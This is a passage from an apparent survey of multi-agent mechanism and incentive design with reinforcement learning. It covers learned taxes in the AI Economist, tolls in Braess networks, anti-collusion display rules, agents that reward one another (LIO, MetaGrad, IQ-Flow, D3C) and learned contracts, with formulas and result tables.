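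Computation grows with the number of joint actions, which multiplies with every added agent. The method is also designed for one-shot games, so to use it on a long Markov game, a designer would have to write the game as a table of complete strategies, which is rarely practical.

Even with an exact solver, the result would still depend on the selection rule. In the Stag Hunt without a subsidy, an agent advised to hunt obeys only if its partner hunts in at least two-thirds of the rounds in which the agent gets that advice. The maximum-entropy equilibrium, with no tolerance for disobedience, has both agents hunting in 37% of rounds, both gathering in 26%, and one of each in the rest. A subsidy of 0.5 lowers the threshold to one-half, so the rule can select a more random pattern in which all four outcomes are equally likely. Joint hunting drops to 25%, and the agents' total reward, excluding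 the subsidy, falls from 6.2 to 5.5. It does not return to 6.2 until the subsidy reaches about 1.75. A designer who followed this gradient from zero would conclude that subsidising hunting is harmful, although the same subsidy makes gradual learners more likely to end up hunting.

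## Simulated economies with a learning designer

A gradient method must calculate how the agents' response changes with the design. A designer can avoid that calculation by treating the agents as a black box. The designer picks a design, lets simulated agents learn under it, scores the outcome and uses the score to choose the next design. The agents can then follow any learning rule, and the designer's objective need not be differentiable. But each score requires a full training run, so the designer must either work with few scores or reduce the computation each run takes.

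### Searching with a few expensive trials

In Braess's paradox, adding a road makes everyone's trip longer. Suppose drivers cross a town by one of two routes. One starts on a narrow road and ends on a wide one, and the other does the reverse. A wide road always takes an hour, while a narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. With half the drivers on each route, everyone needs 1.5 hours. If the city opens a short link from the first narrow road straight to the second, everyone takes it, both narrow roads fill up, and the trip takes 2 hours.

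If the city charges a toll on the link worth τ hours to a driver, where τ is at most 0.5, a share 1 − 2τ of the drivers keep using the link, and the average travel time is 1.5 + (1 − 2τ)²/2 hours. At a toll of 0.5, nobody uses the link or pays the toll, and the trip takes 1.5 hours again. A city that did not know this formula could simulate how drivers respond to three or four tolls and fit a curve to the results.

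Bayesian optimisation is a systematic version of this. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible score functions, updates it after every trial, and then tries the design with the highest expected improvement on the best score so far. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) use this search to choose the design and multi-agent reinforcement learning to train the agents. They note that updating the design and the agents' policies at the same time generally has no convergence guarantee, so they train the agents to convergence before each new trial.

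In a Braess network, their search found a toll on the middle road that spread the traffic evenly. A second test used a network of 8 junctions and 13 roads, modelled on part of London. After 150 trials, the search had settled on tolls for three roads, which reduced congestion and raised the drivers' total reward. In a third test, 2,000 agents chose where to locate, like taxi drivers who all prefer the same district but dislike crowding. The designer added rewards to move the agents toward a target distribution, and the mismatch fell almost to zero. The method could handle so many agents because each one responds only to the density of the others.

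The theory covers Markov potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Each agent that improves its own return this way also raises the potential, which is why learning tends to converge in these games. Mguni and colleagues state that adding the designer's payments keeps the game in this class. This holds for a toll that depends only on how many drivers use a road, but not for every payment rule. For example, if the agents' only returns are payments that follow the rules of rock-paper-scissors, the game has no potential.

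The argument also assumes that equilibria shift continuously with the payments. This assumption fails in the Stag Hunt, a potential game in which joint gathering abruptly stops being an equilibrium once the subsidy passes 2. A search that takes large steps can still find such a jump, but a gradient method would miss it.

### The AI Economist

Bayesian optimisation works best when the design is a short list of numbers that stay fixed during a run. A tax authority may want to revise many rates each year as the economy changes, so its design is a policy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) train such a policy by reinforcement learning, alongside the agents who pay the tax.

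In the simulated economy Gather-Trade-Build, four agents on a 25 × 25 grid or ten on a 40 × 40 grid collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the agent's fixed building skill. Agents post bids and offers of up to 10 coins, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. Without being instructed to, skilled agents learn to buy materials and build, while the others learn to gather and sell.

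An agent with C coins that has done a total of L units of labour has the utility

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23.

An extra coin is worth about 0.35 units of labour to an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 to one with 1,000. Building a house takes 2.1 units. The least skilled builder earns 10 coins from a house. If it has 100 coins, those 10 are worth about 3.4 units, so it builds if the materials are cheap enough. At a tax rate of 60% in a four-agent economy, it keeps 4 coins and gets back 1.5 as its share of the revenue, worth about 1.9 units in total, so it would not build even if the materials were free.

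At the start of each tax year, the designer sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The agents share the tax revenue equally. The designer observes prices, possessions and past incomes, but not the agents' skills.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues tried two objectives. The first is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income. The second multiplies total income by an equality score, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. If four agents have 100, 100, 100 and 700 coins, equality is 0.4 and the product is 400. If taxes change these amounts to 150, 150, 150 and 350, total income falls by a fifth, but equality rises to 0.75 and the product rises to 600.

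### Training both levels

Learning at both levels at once is unstable. Every change in the tax rates alters what the agents should do, every change in their behaviour alters which rates are best, and both sides are also experimenting at random. Most of an untrained agent's experiments cost labour and earn nothing, so it can easily settle on doing nothing at all. Zheng, Trott and colleagues therefore bring in the difficulties in stages:

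1. The agents first learn in an economy without taxes, while the cost of labour rises gradually to its full level.
2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10%, which rises over 27 million steps. A strong entropy bonus keeps the designer's choices close to random, so the agents meet many different schedules and learn to respond to whatever rates they observe.
3. The bonus shrinks over the first 50 million steps with taxes, and the designer begins to optimise. Both levels then continue to learn together until the billionth step.

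The benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at each income level as

τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a · e).

Here G is the average weight the designer gives to people above that income, and a measures how quickly incomes thin out there. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%.

Saez's formula assumes that people decide once how much to work, and that nobody's best choice depends on anyone else's. In a one-step economy of 100 agents that meets these assumptions, the learned tax rates closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. So the training method can find a known optimum, at least where agents do not interact.

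### Gains over the Saez tax

In Gather-Trade-Build the agents do interact, through the market for wood and stone. On a map with four connected areas, the learned taxes improved on the Saez tax by these margins:

| Designer's objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Income-weighted utility | more than 8% | more than 2% |
| Equality times productivity | more than 12% | 8.6% |

The Saez tax was a strong baseline because Zheng, Trott and colleagues had tuned its elasticity by trial and error for each economy and objective. Even so, a simplified US federal tax schedule often beat it on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. On a second map, divided by water, the learned taxes had the highest average welfare in all four scenarios, but in one of them their lead over the federal schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

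The first map's results are averages over ten training runs and the second map's over five. These runs differ in their random numbers but use the same fixed set of skills, so the significance tests do not show whether the gains would hold for a different population. With four agents, the best builder is a quarter of the population. Both margins were smaller with ten agents, though two population sizes are too few to establish a trend.

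With four agents, the learned schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above. Zheng, Trott and colleagues say the economy is too complex to explain such schedules intuitively, but they trace one effect that the Saez formula omits. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although neither ever reaches that bracket.

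They also estimated the elasticity in the usual way, by regressing total income on the share that agents keep under various flat taxes. This gave 0.87, but the Saez tax produced the most welfare with an elasticity of about 3. With G = 0.4 and a = 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 26% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% for an elasticity of 3. Zheng, Trott and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to interactions between agents. The tuned value could also be compensating for other things the formula leaves out, and the search used only three runs for each value.

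High earners learned to time their income, alternating between high and low years, which lowered their total tax compared with earning the same average amount every year. This works where marginal rates fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. Uneven earnings can't reduce the total if marginal rates only rise with income, as they do in the federal schedule, and the agents did not shift income under it. The welfare gains in the table already account for this behaviour, because the agents were free to shift income under the learned taxes.

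### Rewarding the designer after the agents adapt

A designer that learns alongside the agents evaluates each new design while their behaviour is still partly adapted to earlier ones. In the Braess town, a new toll of 0.5 leaves the trip at 2 hours until drivers change their routes. If the city evaluated the toll before then, it would see no benefit and might drop it.

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) gives two conditions under which the designer's best policy and the agents' response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. The agents must respond fully to each policy the designer tries, and the designer's score must come only from play against that response. The paper points out that the AI Economist does not train its agents to convergence for each designer policy and seems to reward the designer in the meantime, so it is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. The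 early phase of random taxes reduces the problem, because agents that have already experienced many tax schedules can adjust to a new one immediately. But each agent observes only the current rates, not how the designer would change them next year if incomes rose.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that a designer can fail to learn its best policy when the agents respond perfectly from the first step. They construct a game in which neither Q-learning nor policy gradients can find that policy. The problem is that the designer never has to carry out an effective threat, so it can't learn the threat's value from experience. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a leader can commit to cooperating as long as its partner does and to punishing any defection. The partner's best response is to cooperate always, so the leader never experiences a defection under this policy. If it does meet a defection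 while trying some other policy, the rewards it sees there can teach it not to punish.

They make the agents' adaptation part of the designer's learning task. Each designer episode has two segments. In the first, the agents learn to respond to the designer's policy, and the designer acts but receives no reward. In the second, the agents' policies stay fixed and the designer collects its reward. The designer now encounters defections while the agents are learning, and its later reward reflects how it handled them. Formally, the designer faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a kind of problem that ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to solve.

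The designer must follow the same policy in both segments. Otherwise it could set low taxes while the agents learn and raise them once its reward counts. In one experiment, learning failed because the designer's observations included a step counter, which let it tell the segments apart.

These episodes are long, and the reward comes only at the end. Gerstgrasser and Parkes shorten them by training one agent in advance against many random leader policies. At the start of each episode, this agent learns how the leader would act in each possible situation, then responds without further training. In 12 repeated two-action games, the leader came close to the best possible result after about 50,000 steps. When the agents instead re-learned by Q-learning in every episode, the leader needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still far from the best result after 2 million.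 The method requires that a few queries be enough to reveal the leader's policy, which is easy in a game with five states but much harder when the leader is a designer that reacts to a whole economy.

### Display rules that stop sellers from colluding

Online marketplaces choose which sellers to show to a customer. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, train a display rule with the two-segment method, an early version of which had served to design auctions. Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 set prices by Q-learning, and each sees the prices from the previous period. They can choose among five prices between 0.95 and 2.10. With both sellers on display, the study's demand formula gives these outcomes per period:

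| Price that both charge | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 1.53 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1.81 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2.10 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

In a single period, the only equilibrium among these four prices is for both sellers to charge 1.53. If both charge 1.81, either could earn 0.36 by dropping to 1.53. But sellers that remember the last prices can learn to respond to a price cut by cutting their own, which makes undercutting unprofitable in the long run. The sellers make no agreement, so antitrust law probably does not forbid them from keeping prices high this way.

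The designer sets a price threshold and hides any seller whose price is above it. If the threshold is just above cost, sellers can choose only between a small profit and none. Brero and colleagues prove that, in a repeated game with continuous prices and a fixed end, some threshold rule brings consumer surplus as close as desired to its maximum in the game's only equilibrium.

Each training episode gave the sellers 50,000 steps to adapt and then rewarded the designer over 30 steps, so a full run of 50 million steps contained only about a thousand episodes. In all ten runs, the sellers ended up charging the lowest price above cost, and consumer surplus came close to 0.94. Designers that learned alongside the sellers, without separate periods for adaptation and reward, did not outperform the better of two hand-made rules from earlier work. Those rules are limited by showing only one seller,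 which gives a surplus of just 0.77 even at a price of 1.24. The method worked about equally well when the designer could not see the sellers' internal estimates, as would be the case on a real platform.

Brero and colleagues then raised the sellers' costs to 1.38 and 1.67 without retraining the rule. A fixed threshold of about 1.24 now hid every seller who charged enough to make a profit, and consumer surplus fell to zero. A threshold that varies with current prices can avoid this, but only if training prepares it for unfamiliar prices. When sellers quoted random prices in 40% of the rewarded steps, the resulting rule admitted higher-priced sellers when costs were high and still limited collusion at the original cost. A fixed threshold failed even with this training because no single value suits the original cost and both higher ones.

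This is the familiar problem of setting a price cap without knowing the costs, and random prices only partly solve it. The study also assumes that the platform wants to maximise consumer surplus, but a platform that takes a percentage of every sale may prefer higher prices.

### Dividing a shared resource on a network

A learned rule can also fail when the simulation runs longer or the agents' connections change. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) studies 50 individuals on a network, each at the centre of a resource pool shared with its neighbours. A cooperator with four neighbours and 20 units of resources puts 2.5 units into each of five pools, its own and its neighbours'. Each pool grows by half, up to a limit, and the designer decides how to divide it. An individual with fewer than 5 units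 cannot cooperate.

These individuals learn by imitation rather than reinforcement. Each compares its earnings with those of a random neighbour and tends to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more. With a gap of 2 units, for example, it does so 88% of the time.

Under equal division, which rewards free-riders, cooperation fell to almost nothing. Division in proportion to contributions kept about half the population cooperating, but defectors received nothing, fell below the minimum and could never return. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 under perfect equality and close to 1 under extreme inequality, reached about 0.65. The learned designer brought cooperation close to 100% in 200-step tests, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3 on networks with a few highly connected hubs, even though its reward depended only on average resources.

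All eight training runs without guidance failed. Seven of eight succeeded when the designer began by imitating three hand-made rules, including one that shifts between equal and proportional division as the pool changes. All eight failed when it had only the equal and proportional rules to imitate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learning can improve on a good human rule than that it can discover one from scratch.

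The learned designer became less reliable on new networks over 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of a training episode. On two of the four network types, cooperation rose at first and later declined, while inequality grew. Oin and colleagues had also approximated the designer's choices with a simple mixture of equal division, proportional division and leaving the pool to the individual at its centre. The weights depend on local wealth and on how many neighbours that individual has. This simplified rule sustained high cooperation on all four network types, and people can read and question it before anyone uses it.

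### From simulated to real economies

A single simulated economy can disprove a general claim. Gather-Trade-Build shows that the Saez formula can produce poor tax rates from a standard elasticity estimate when agents trade with each other. The marketplace study shows that a rule that is nearly perfect at one cost can be worthless at another. These findings hold whether or not the simulation resembles a real country, and a designer can use them to decide what to check.

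Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare measure and on the responses that the simulation allows. An agent in Gather-Trade-Build can work less or shift its income between years, but it cannot hide income, emigrate or learn a new skill. If a tax would drive people to do any of these things, the simulation omits the resulting economic cost.

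Later simulations are larger, and their results vary widely. Rawat describes a 2025 study by Mi and colleagues with 1,000 simulated households, in which a learned policy produced four times as much output per person as the Saez tax and nineteen times as much as the 2022 US federal schedule. A change in income tax would not plausibly multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so the figure reflects the simulator more than the effect of taxes. In a 2022 model by Curry and colleagues, with 100 workers, 10 firms and a government, learning led to several very different approximate equilibria. A designer who trains such a model only once will see just one of the outcomes the economy could reach.

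In an earlier stage of their project, Zheng, Trott and colleagues also tried a learned tax schedule on human players. They say that their taxes are not ready for real use and that future simulations need to be calibrated to real data. They had already chosen skills and the disutility of labour so that incomes roughly resembled the US distribution in 2018. But matching incomes under one tax system does not show how people would respond to another. In their one-step economy, the disutility of labour rises with the power 3.5 of hours worked, which implies a labour-supply elasticity of 0.4. If the power were 2, the elasticity would be 1, and a different spread of skills could produce exactly the same incomes without a tax. A flat tax of 50% would then cut incomes by 24% in the first economy and by half in the second.

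## Simulated social dilemmas with learned incentives

Gerstgrasser and Parkes delay the designer's reward because agents need time to respond to a payment. A designer that knows how the agents learn can instead calculate how a payment will affect their next learning step.

### Looking one learning step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) studies two learners that repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. A planner watches their actions and adds a reward or a punishment to each learner's payoff.

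In the simplest case, the planner pays player 1 an amount c for cooperating. Player i cooperates with probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵢ)) and adjusts θᵢ by gradient ascent with step size η. The derivative of p₁ with respect to θ₁ is p₁(1 − p₁), so player 1's next step is

Δθ₁ = η · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + c · p₁(1 − p₁)],

where V₁ is its expected payoff without the payment. The planner wants to raise W, the sum of the players' original payoffs, as it will stand after both have taken their step. For small steps,

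W(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ W(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₁ · ∂W/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂W/∂θ₂.

The payment appears only in Δθ₁, so the derivative with respect to c is

η · p₁(1 − p₁) · ∂W/∂θ₁ = η · [p₁(1 − p₁)]² · ∂W/∂p₁.

The planner changes c in proportion to this. In the experiments, the planner is a small neural network that sets separate payments for each of the four outcomes, but it follows the same rule.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Baumann and colleagues use, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. W is then 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂, so ∂W/∂p₁ is always 2. The derivative of W with respect to the payment is 0.07η if player 1 cooperates a quarter of the time and 0.0002η if it cooperates 1% of the time, so a planner introduced after the players have settled on defection learns about 360 times more slowly. This derivative is never negative, so the planner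 would keep raising the payment past the 1 unit that offsets the gain from defecting. To limit this, Baumann and colleagues cap the payment at 3 and slightly penalize the planner for making payments.

Baumann and colleagues ran each game ten times for 4,000 episodes, starting from a cooperation probability of 25%. They then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. In Chicken, the third game, defecting gives a player a higher reward than cooperating if the opponent cooperates, but a lower one if the opponent defects.

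| Probability of mutual cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

After the planner was turned off, cooperation lasted only in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium without payments. In the prisoner's dilemma the planner had to stay on, but it became cheap to run because it switched from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection once defection was rare, and so seldom had to punish. Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that cooperation has a positive price does not apply here because their designer cannot punish.

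These results rely on a planner with access to the players' policy parameters, their gradients and the exact expected payoffs. The planner did much worse when payoffs were estimated from sampled play. The next table counts both rewards and punishments as payments and compares them with the most that full cooperation could add to the players' total payoff.

| Per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
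|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gain | 3.98 | 0.56 | 4.00 |
| Payments, exact payoffs | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Payments, estimated payoffs | 3.31 | 2.65 | 4.89 |
| Mutual cooperation, estimated payoffs | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

When it used estimates, the planner gave out more in incentives than the largest possible gain in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Its incentives also exceeded the gain in the prisoner's dilemma, since 61.3% mutual cooperation adds at most about 3.2. The potential gain in Chicken is small because one player usually cooperates even without incentives.

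Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other, so it could not make joint defection worse for both players. It did as well as before in Chicken and reached 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 69.2% in the Stag Hunt, where results varied greatly between runs.

The method has not scaled easily. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) applies it to the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 3 × 3 grid. Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but collecting one of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. If both take every coin they can, they average zero. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, the total was somewhat above zero but varied widely, and in one run a player finished well below zero. Baumann calls the training brittle, even though the planner had access to the learners'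 exact value functions.

### Agents that pay one another

The payer need not be a central planner. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, give every agent a second neural network that decides how much to reward each of the others for what they just did. The method, called LIO, repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and hand out rewards.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus what it received.
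3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive network to increase its own original reward in that new episode, minus a charge for what it gave away.

The gradient in the last step passes through the other agents' policy updates, as in the planner's rule. But LIO measures the effect of an incentive after the recipients have learned from it, while Baumann's planner predicts that effect.

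Yang, Li and colleagues introduced a test called the Escape Room. Each agent that leaves through a door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only if a set number of other agents pull a lever, and each of those agents loses 1. The best total is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. Over 20 runs, LIO came close to both totals, while ordinary policy-gradient agents got negative totals. Other agents could also give rewards but learned to do so by ordinary reinforcement learning, as if giving were just another action. They sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run. So the ability to give rewards was not enough, and the agents also needed a way to connect those rewards with later changes in behaviour.

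In Cleanup, a grid world, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, which gives no reward. Of two LIO agents, one cleaned the river while the other, the harvester, collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward came close to that of a single controller trained to run both agents. The incentives were less stable than the behaviour. Late in training, the harvester also rewarded scripted partners that fired the cleaning beam and missed. It had probably stopped distinguishing misses from successful cleaning because its real partner no longer missed.

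In the main version, each agent has access to the others' parameters and gradients. A decentralised version estimates the others' policies from their actions. It also solved the Escape Room, but more slowly. It still requires access to the others' observations and rewards, and assumes that they learn by policy gradient.

Agents that reward others to benefit themselves do not necessarily produce the best outcome for the group. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But when they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. The two agents' combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. They list the misuse of incentives to exploit others as an open problem.

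### A central designer trained by meta-gradients

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) give control of the incentives back to a central designer, which maximises the group's total reward. Their method, MetaGrad, trains the designer with a meta-gradient, a gradient that passes through another learner's update, as in LIO. It differentiates through one update at a time, so it has the usual bias of short unrolling. The designer has access to the agents' parameters and gradients, although Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that it could use models fitted to the agents' behaviour instead.

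In the best outcome of an Escape Room with five agents, two of which must pull a lever, the other three collect 10 each, the lever-pullers lose 1 each, and the designer gives each lever-puller slightly over 1, for a designer score of almost 26. With ten agents and five lever-pullers, the best score is almost 40. MetaGrad reached both. A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning alongside the agents, as in the AI Economist, failed in seven of eight runs, and the exception used the random seed that Yang, Wang and colleagues had used to tune the settings. In two-agent Cleanup, MetaGrad led one agent to clean while the other harvested apples, whereas both agents competed for apples under the ordinary designer.

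In the Escape Room, Yang, Wang and colleagues let the designer's incentives range from 0 to 2 because they already knew that slightly more than 1 was enough. In an unfamiliar dilemma, the designer would also have to find a suitable range.

Their third test was tax design in a smaller version of Gather-Trade-Build, with a 15 × 15 map and episodes of 100 steps. Without staged training, MetaGrad scored higher on equality times productivity than both the ordinary designer and the US federal schedule. Its taxes produced less equality than the federal schedule but more output. With staged training it still beat the ordinary designer, although in one of four runs its score collapsed and fell below the federal schedule's. The ordinary designer never overtook the federal schedule, whereas Zheng, Trott and colleagues had found that it did in the original simulation. These results come from a reimplementation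 with only four runs, so they do not settle which designer is better at setting taxes.

One run shows how looking only one step ahead can mislead the designer. By episode 1,300 it had made incomes nearly equal by taxing skilled agents heavily, and its score reached an early peak because the agents had not yet reacted. They then worked less, and output fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. The designer lowered the taxes and output recovered.

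The gap between the two designers was smaller in the tax test than in the other games. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build earn something at any tax rate, so even an ordinary designer always gets a signal. In the Escape Room, incentives below 1 have no effect, so an ordinary designer learns nothing from trying them.

### Learning incentives from recorded play

A real designer rarely has access to the agents' parameters. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) presents a designer that works from records of states, actions and rewards, without knowing the agents' policies or learning rules. For each agent in each recorded situation, the designer estimates which action would be best for the group, given what the others did, and which would be best for the agent itself under the current incentives. Where the two differ, it changes the incentives until the agent's own best action matches the group's.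 The aim is to remove the dilemma from the game, so that any competent learner will cooperate.

IQ-Flow reached totals of 28 and 45 in the two larger Escape Rooms. These are the same outcomes as MetaGrad's 26 and 40, which are lower only because they subtract the incentives. Guresti and colleagues could not replicate MetaGrad's success with ten agents. In their implementation, it did no better than having no incentives. That could reflect a difference in implementation or settings, but it is a reason to be cautious about a result from a single research group.

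In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow performed as well as agents that each received the group's total reward, and MetaGrad came close. MetaGrad also gave incentives to the harvester, which didn't need them, while IQ-Flow learned not to. Guresti and colleagues then froze the learned incentives and gave them to new agents, which learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained on the group's total. This suggests the incentives did not depend on the particular agents present during training.

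Performance became erratic late in training when the agents' behaviour drifted too far from what the incentives were built for, so Guresti and colleagues restarted the agents every 1,000 episodes, which a designer cannot do with real agents. The method also learned from new records that the agents produced under each version of the incentives, rather than from a fixed archive, and it requires the designer to see every agent's own reward.

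*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives guarantees for a planner that knows the form of the agents' costs but not their parameters. The planner alternates between incentives chosen to reveal private costs and incentives based on its current estimates. After t rounds, its estimation error shrinks as 1/√t, and its accumulated squared shortfall in social cost grows only as √t · log t, so the average shortfall approaches zero. The theory covers games with continuous actions and assumes that the planner regulates the Nash equilibrium, which is a stronger assumption about the agents than IQ-Flow makes.

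### Sharing losses without a designer

Agents can also change their incentives by sharing their rewards, without any added reward from outside. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0, suppose each agent gives a share a of its reward to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 3 and defecting yields 5(1 − a), so cooperating is better if a is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is better if a is above 0.2. Agents that each give away 41% will therefore cooperate, while a designer who could only add rewards had to add 4 per round.

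Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents learn these shares. Their guide is the price of anarchy:

ρ = (highest total loss at any Nash equilibrium) / (lowest total loss possible).

A ρ of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is optimal. In the paper's version of Braess's paradox, four drivers need 65 minutes each without the extra road and 80 with it, so ρ is 80/65, or about 1.23.

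Computing ρ requires both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, which is infeasible in large games. Gemp and colleagues therefore consider only the short line between the agents' current strategies and their next ones. If fᵢ is agent i's loss after sharing, Δt is a small step size and ∇ᵢfᵢ is the gradient with respect to the agent's own strategy, the price of anarchy on that line is at most

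max over i of 1 + Δt · max(0, d(log fᵢ)/dt + ‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² / (μ̄ · fᵢ)),

up to an error of order Δt². The losses must be positive and their gradients must not change too abruptly. The constant μ̄ is set by the user. With μ̄ = 1, the last term cancels the improvement from the agent's own step, leaving the harm that the other agents' steps do to it. If they do no harm, the bound is 1.

Agents start by keeping 99% of their own losses and change the shares only when their losses rise. Reinforcement learners try a random change to the shares for a while, then move them in the opposite direction if results get worse. They need to exchange only their rewards, not their parameters.

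With D3C, the drivers' average commute came close to the optimum, and ten agents in a prisoner's dilemma reduced ρ from 10/9 to 1. In five-agent Cleanup, D3C agents earned more reward, individually and as a group, than agents that did not share. D3C agents took turns cleaning and eating apples, whereas agents trained directly on the group's total reward split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned without earning any reward themselves. In the Coin Game, D3C agents approached the cooperative optimum but sometimes lapsed into taking each other's coins before cooperating again.

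The bound is local, so lowering it does not rule out bad equilibria elsewhere in the game. The scheme also depends on agents keeping to the shares. Suppose one agent in the example above keeps its whole reward while its cooperating partner still hands over 41%. The first agent then gets 5 by defecting and about 4.2 by cooperating, so the dilemma returns. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that sharing leaves the total reward unchanged. They use experiments to support their claim that agents benefit from joining.

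### Learned contracts

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a principal that offers a new contract, a set of payments tied to outcomes, in every state. Payments cannot be negative, and in the single-agent version the principal sees outcomes but not actions. The algorithm starts with any contract policy, such as paying nothing, and alternates:

1. Find the agent's best response to every contract it could be offered, given the principal's policy for later states.
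2. Find the principal's best contracts against that response.

In a task of T steps, the procedure reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium within T + 1 rounds if each step is solved exactly. In this equilibrium, each side's choices are optimal from every state onward. The proof works backwards, showing that the choices in the final step settle first, then those in the step before, and so on.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes's negative result for agents that respond immediately does not apply here because it concerns a leader that can commit to threats it would not want to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, so the principal may end up with less than a leader that can commit to them.

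With several agents, the guarantee holds only if they settle on the equilibrium that the principal prefers. Ivanov and colleagues avoid relying on this by using payments in the style of k-implementation, which make each recommended action dominant. Their principal observes all actions. This difference may explain why Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, whose principal sees only outcomes, wrote in 2026 that they knew of no implementable algorithm for contracts with several agents.

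The experiment used a 7 × 7 Coin Game with 50 steps per episode. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other, and taking the other player's coin carries no penalty, so the dilemma is milder than Baumann's. The principal could access the agents' value estimates during training. Ivanov and colleagues then tested the contracts on new agents that learned from scratch. These agents came close to the optimal total and followed the recommendations in 80–90% of states, for payments of just over 30% of the total reward. A fixed rule that distributed the same proportion of the total without targeting produced clearly lower welfare, so the benefit came from paying in the right states.

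The principal valued a unit of the agents' reward ten times as much as a unit of payment. If it had valued the two equally, the contracts would have been worthwhile only if selfish agents earned less than about 70% of the optimum.

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies simpler contracts that give each agent a linear function of the reward it collects. Agents can reject a contract if its expected return is negative, an option that LIO's recipients lack.

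### Larger tests and changing rewards

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested LIO and other schemes in which agents reward one another, with 20 runs per setting and up to 12 agents. In some tests they rescaled all agents' rewards during training, either multiplying them by ten or more or shrinking them towards zero. Neither change affects which action is better in a prisoner's dilemma, yet LIO's cooperation fell markedly in every environment except the four-player Coin Game. LIO's learned incentives are tied to the size of the original rewards, so an incentive of 1.1 that offsets a gain of 1 from defecting is too small when that gain becomes 10.

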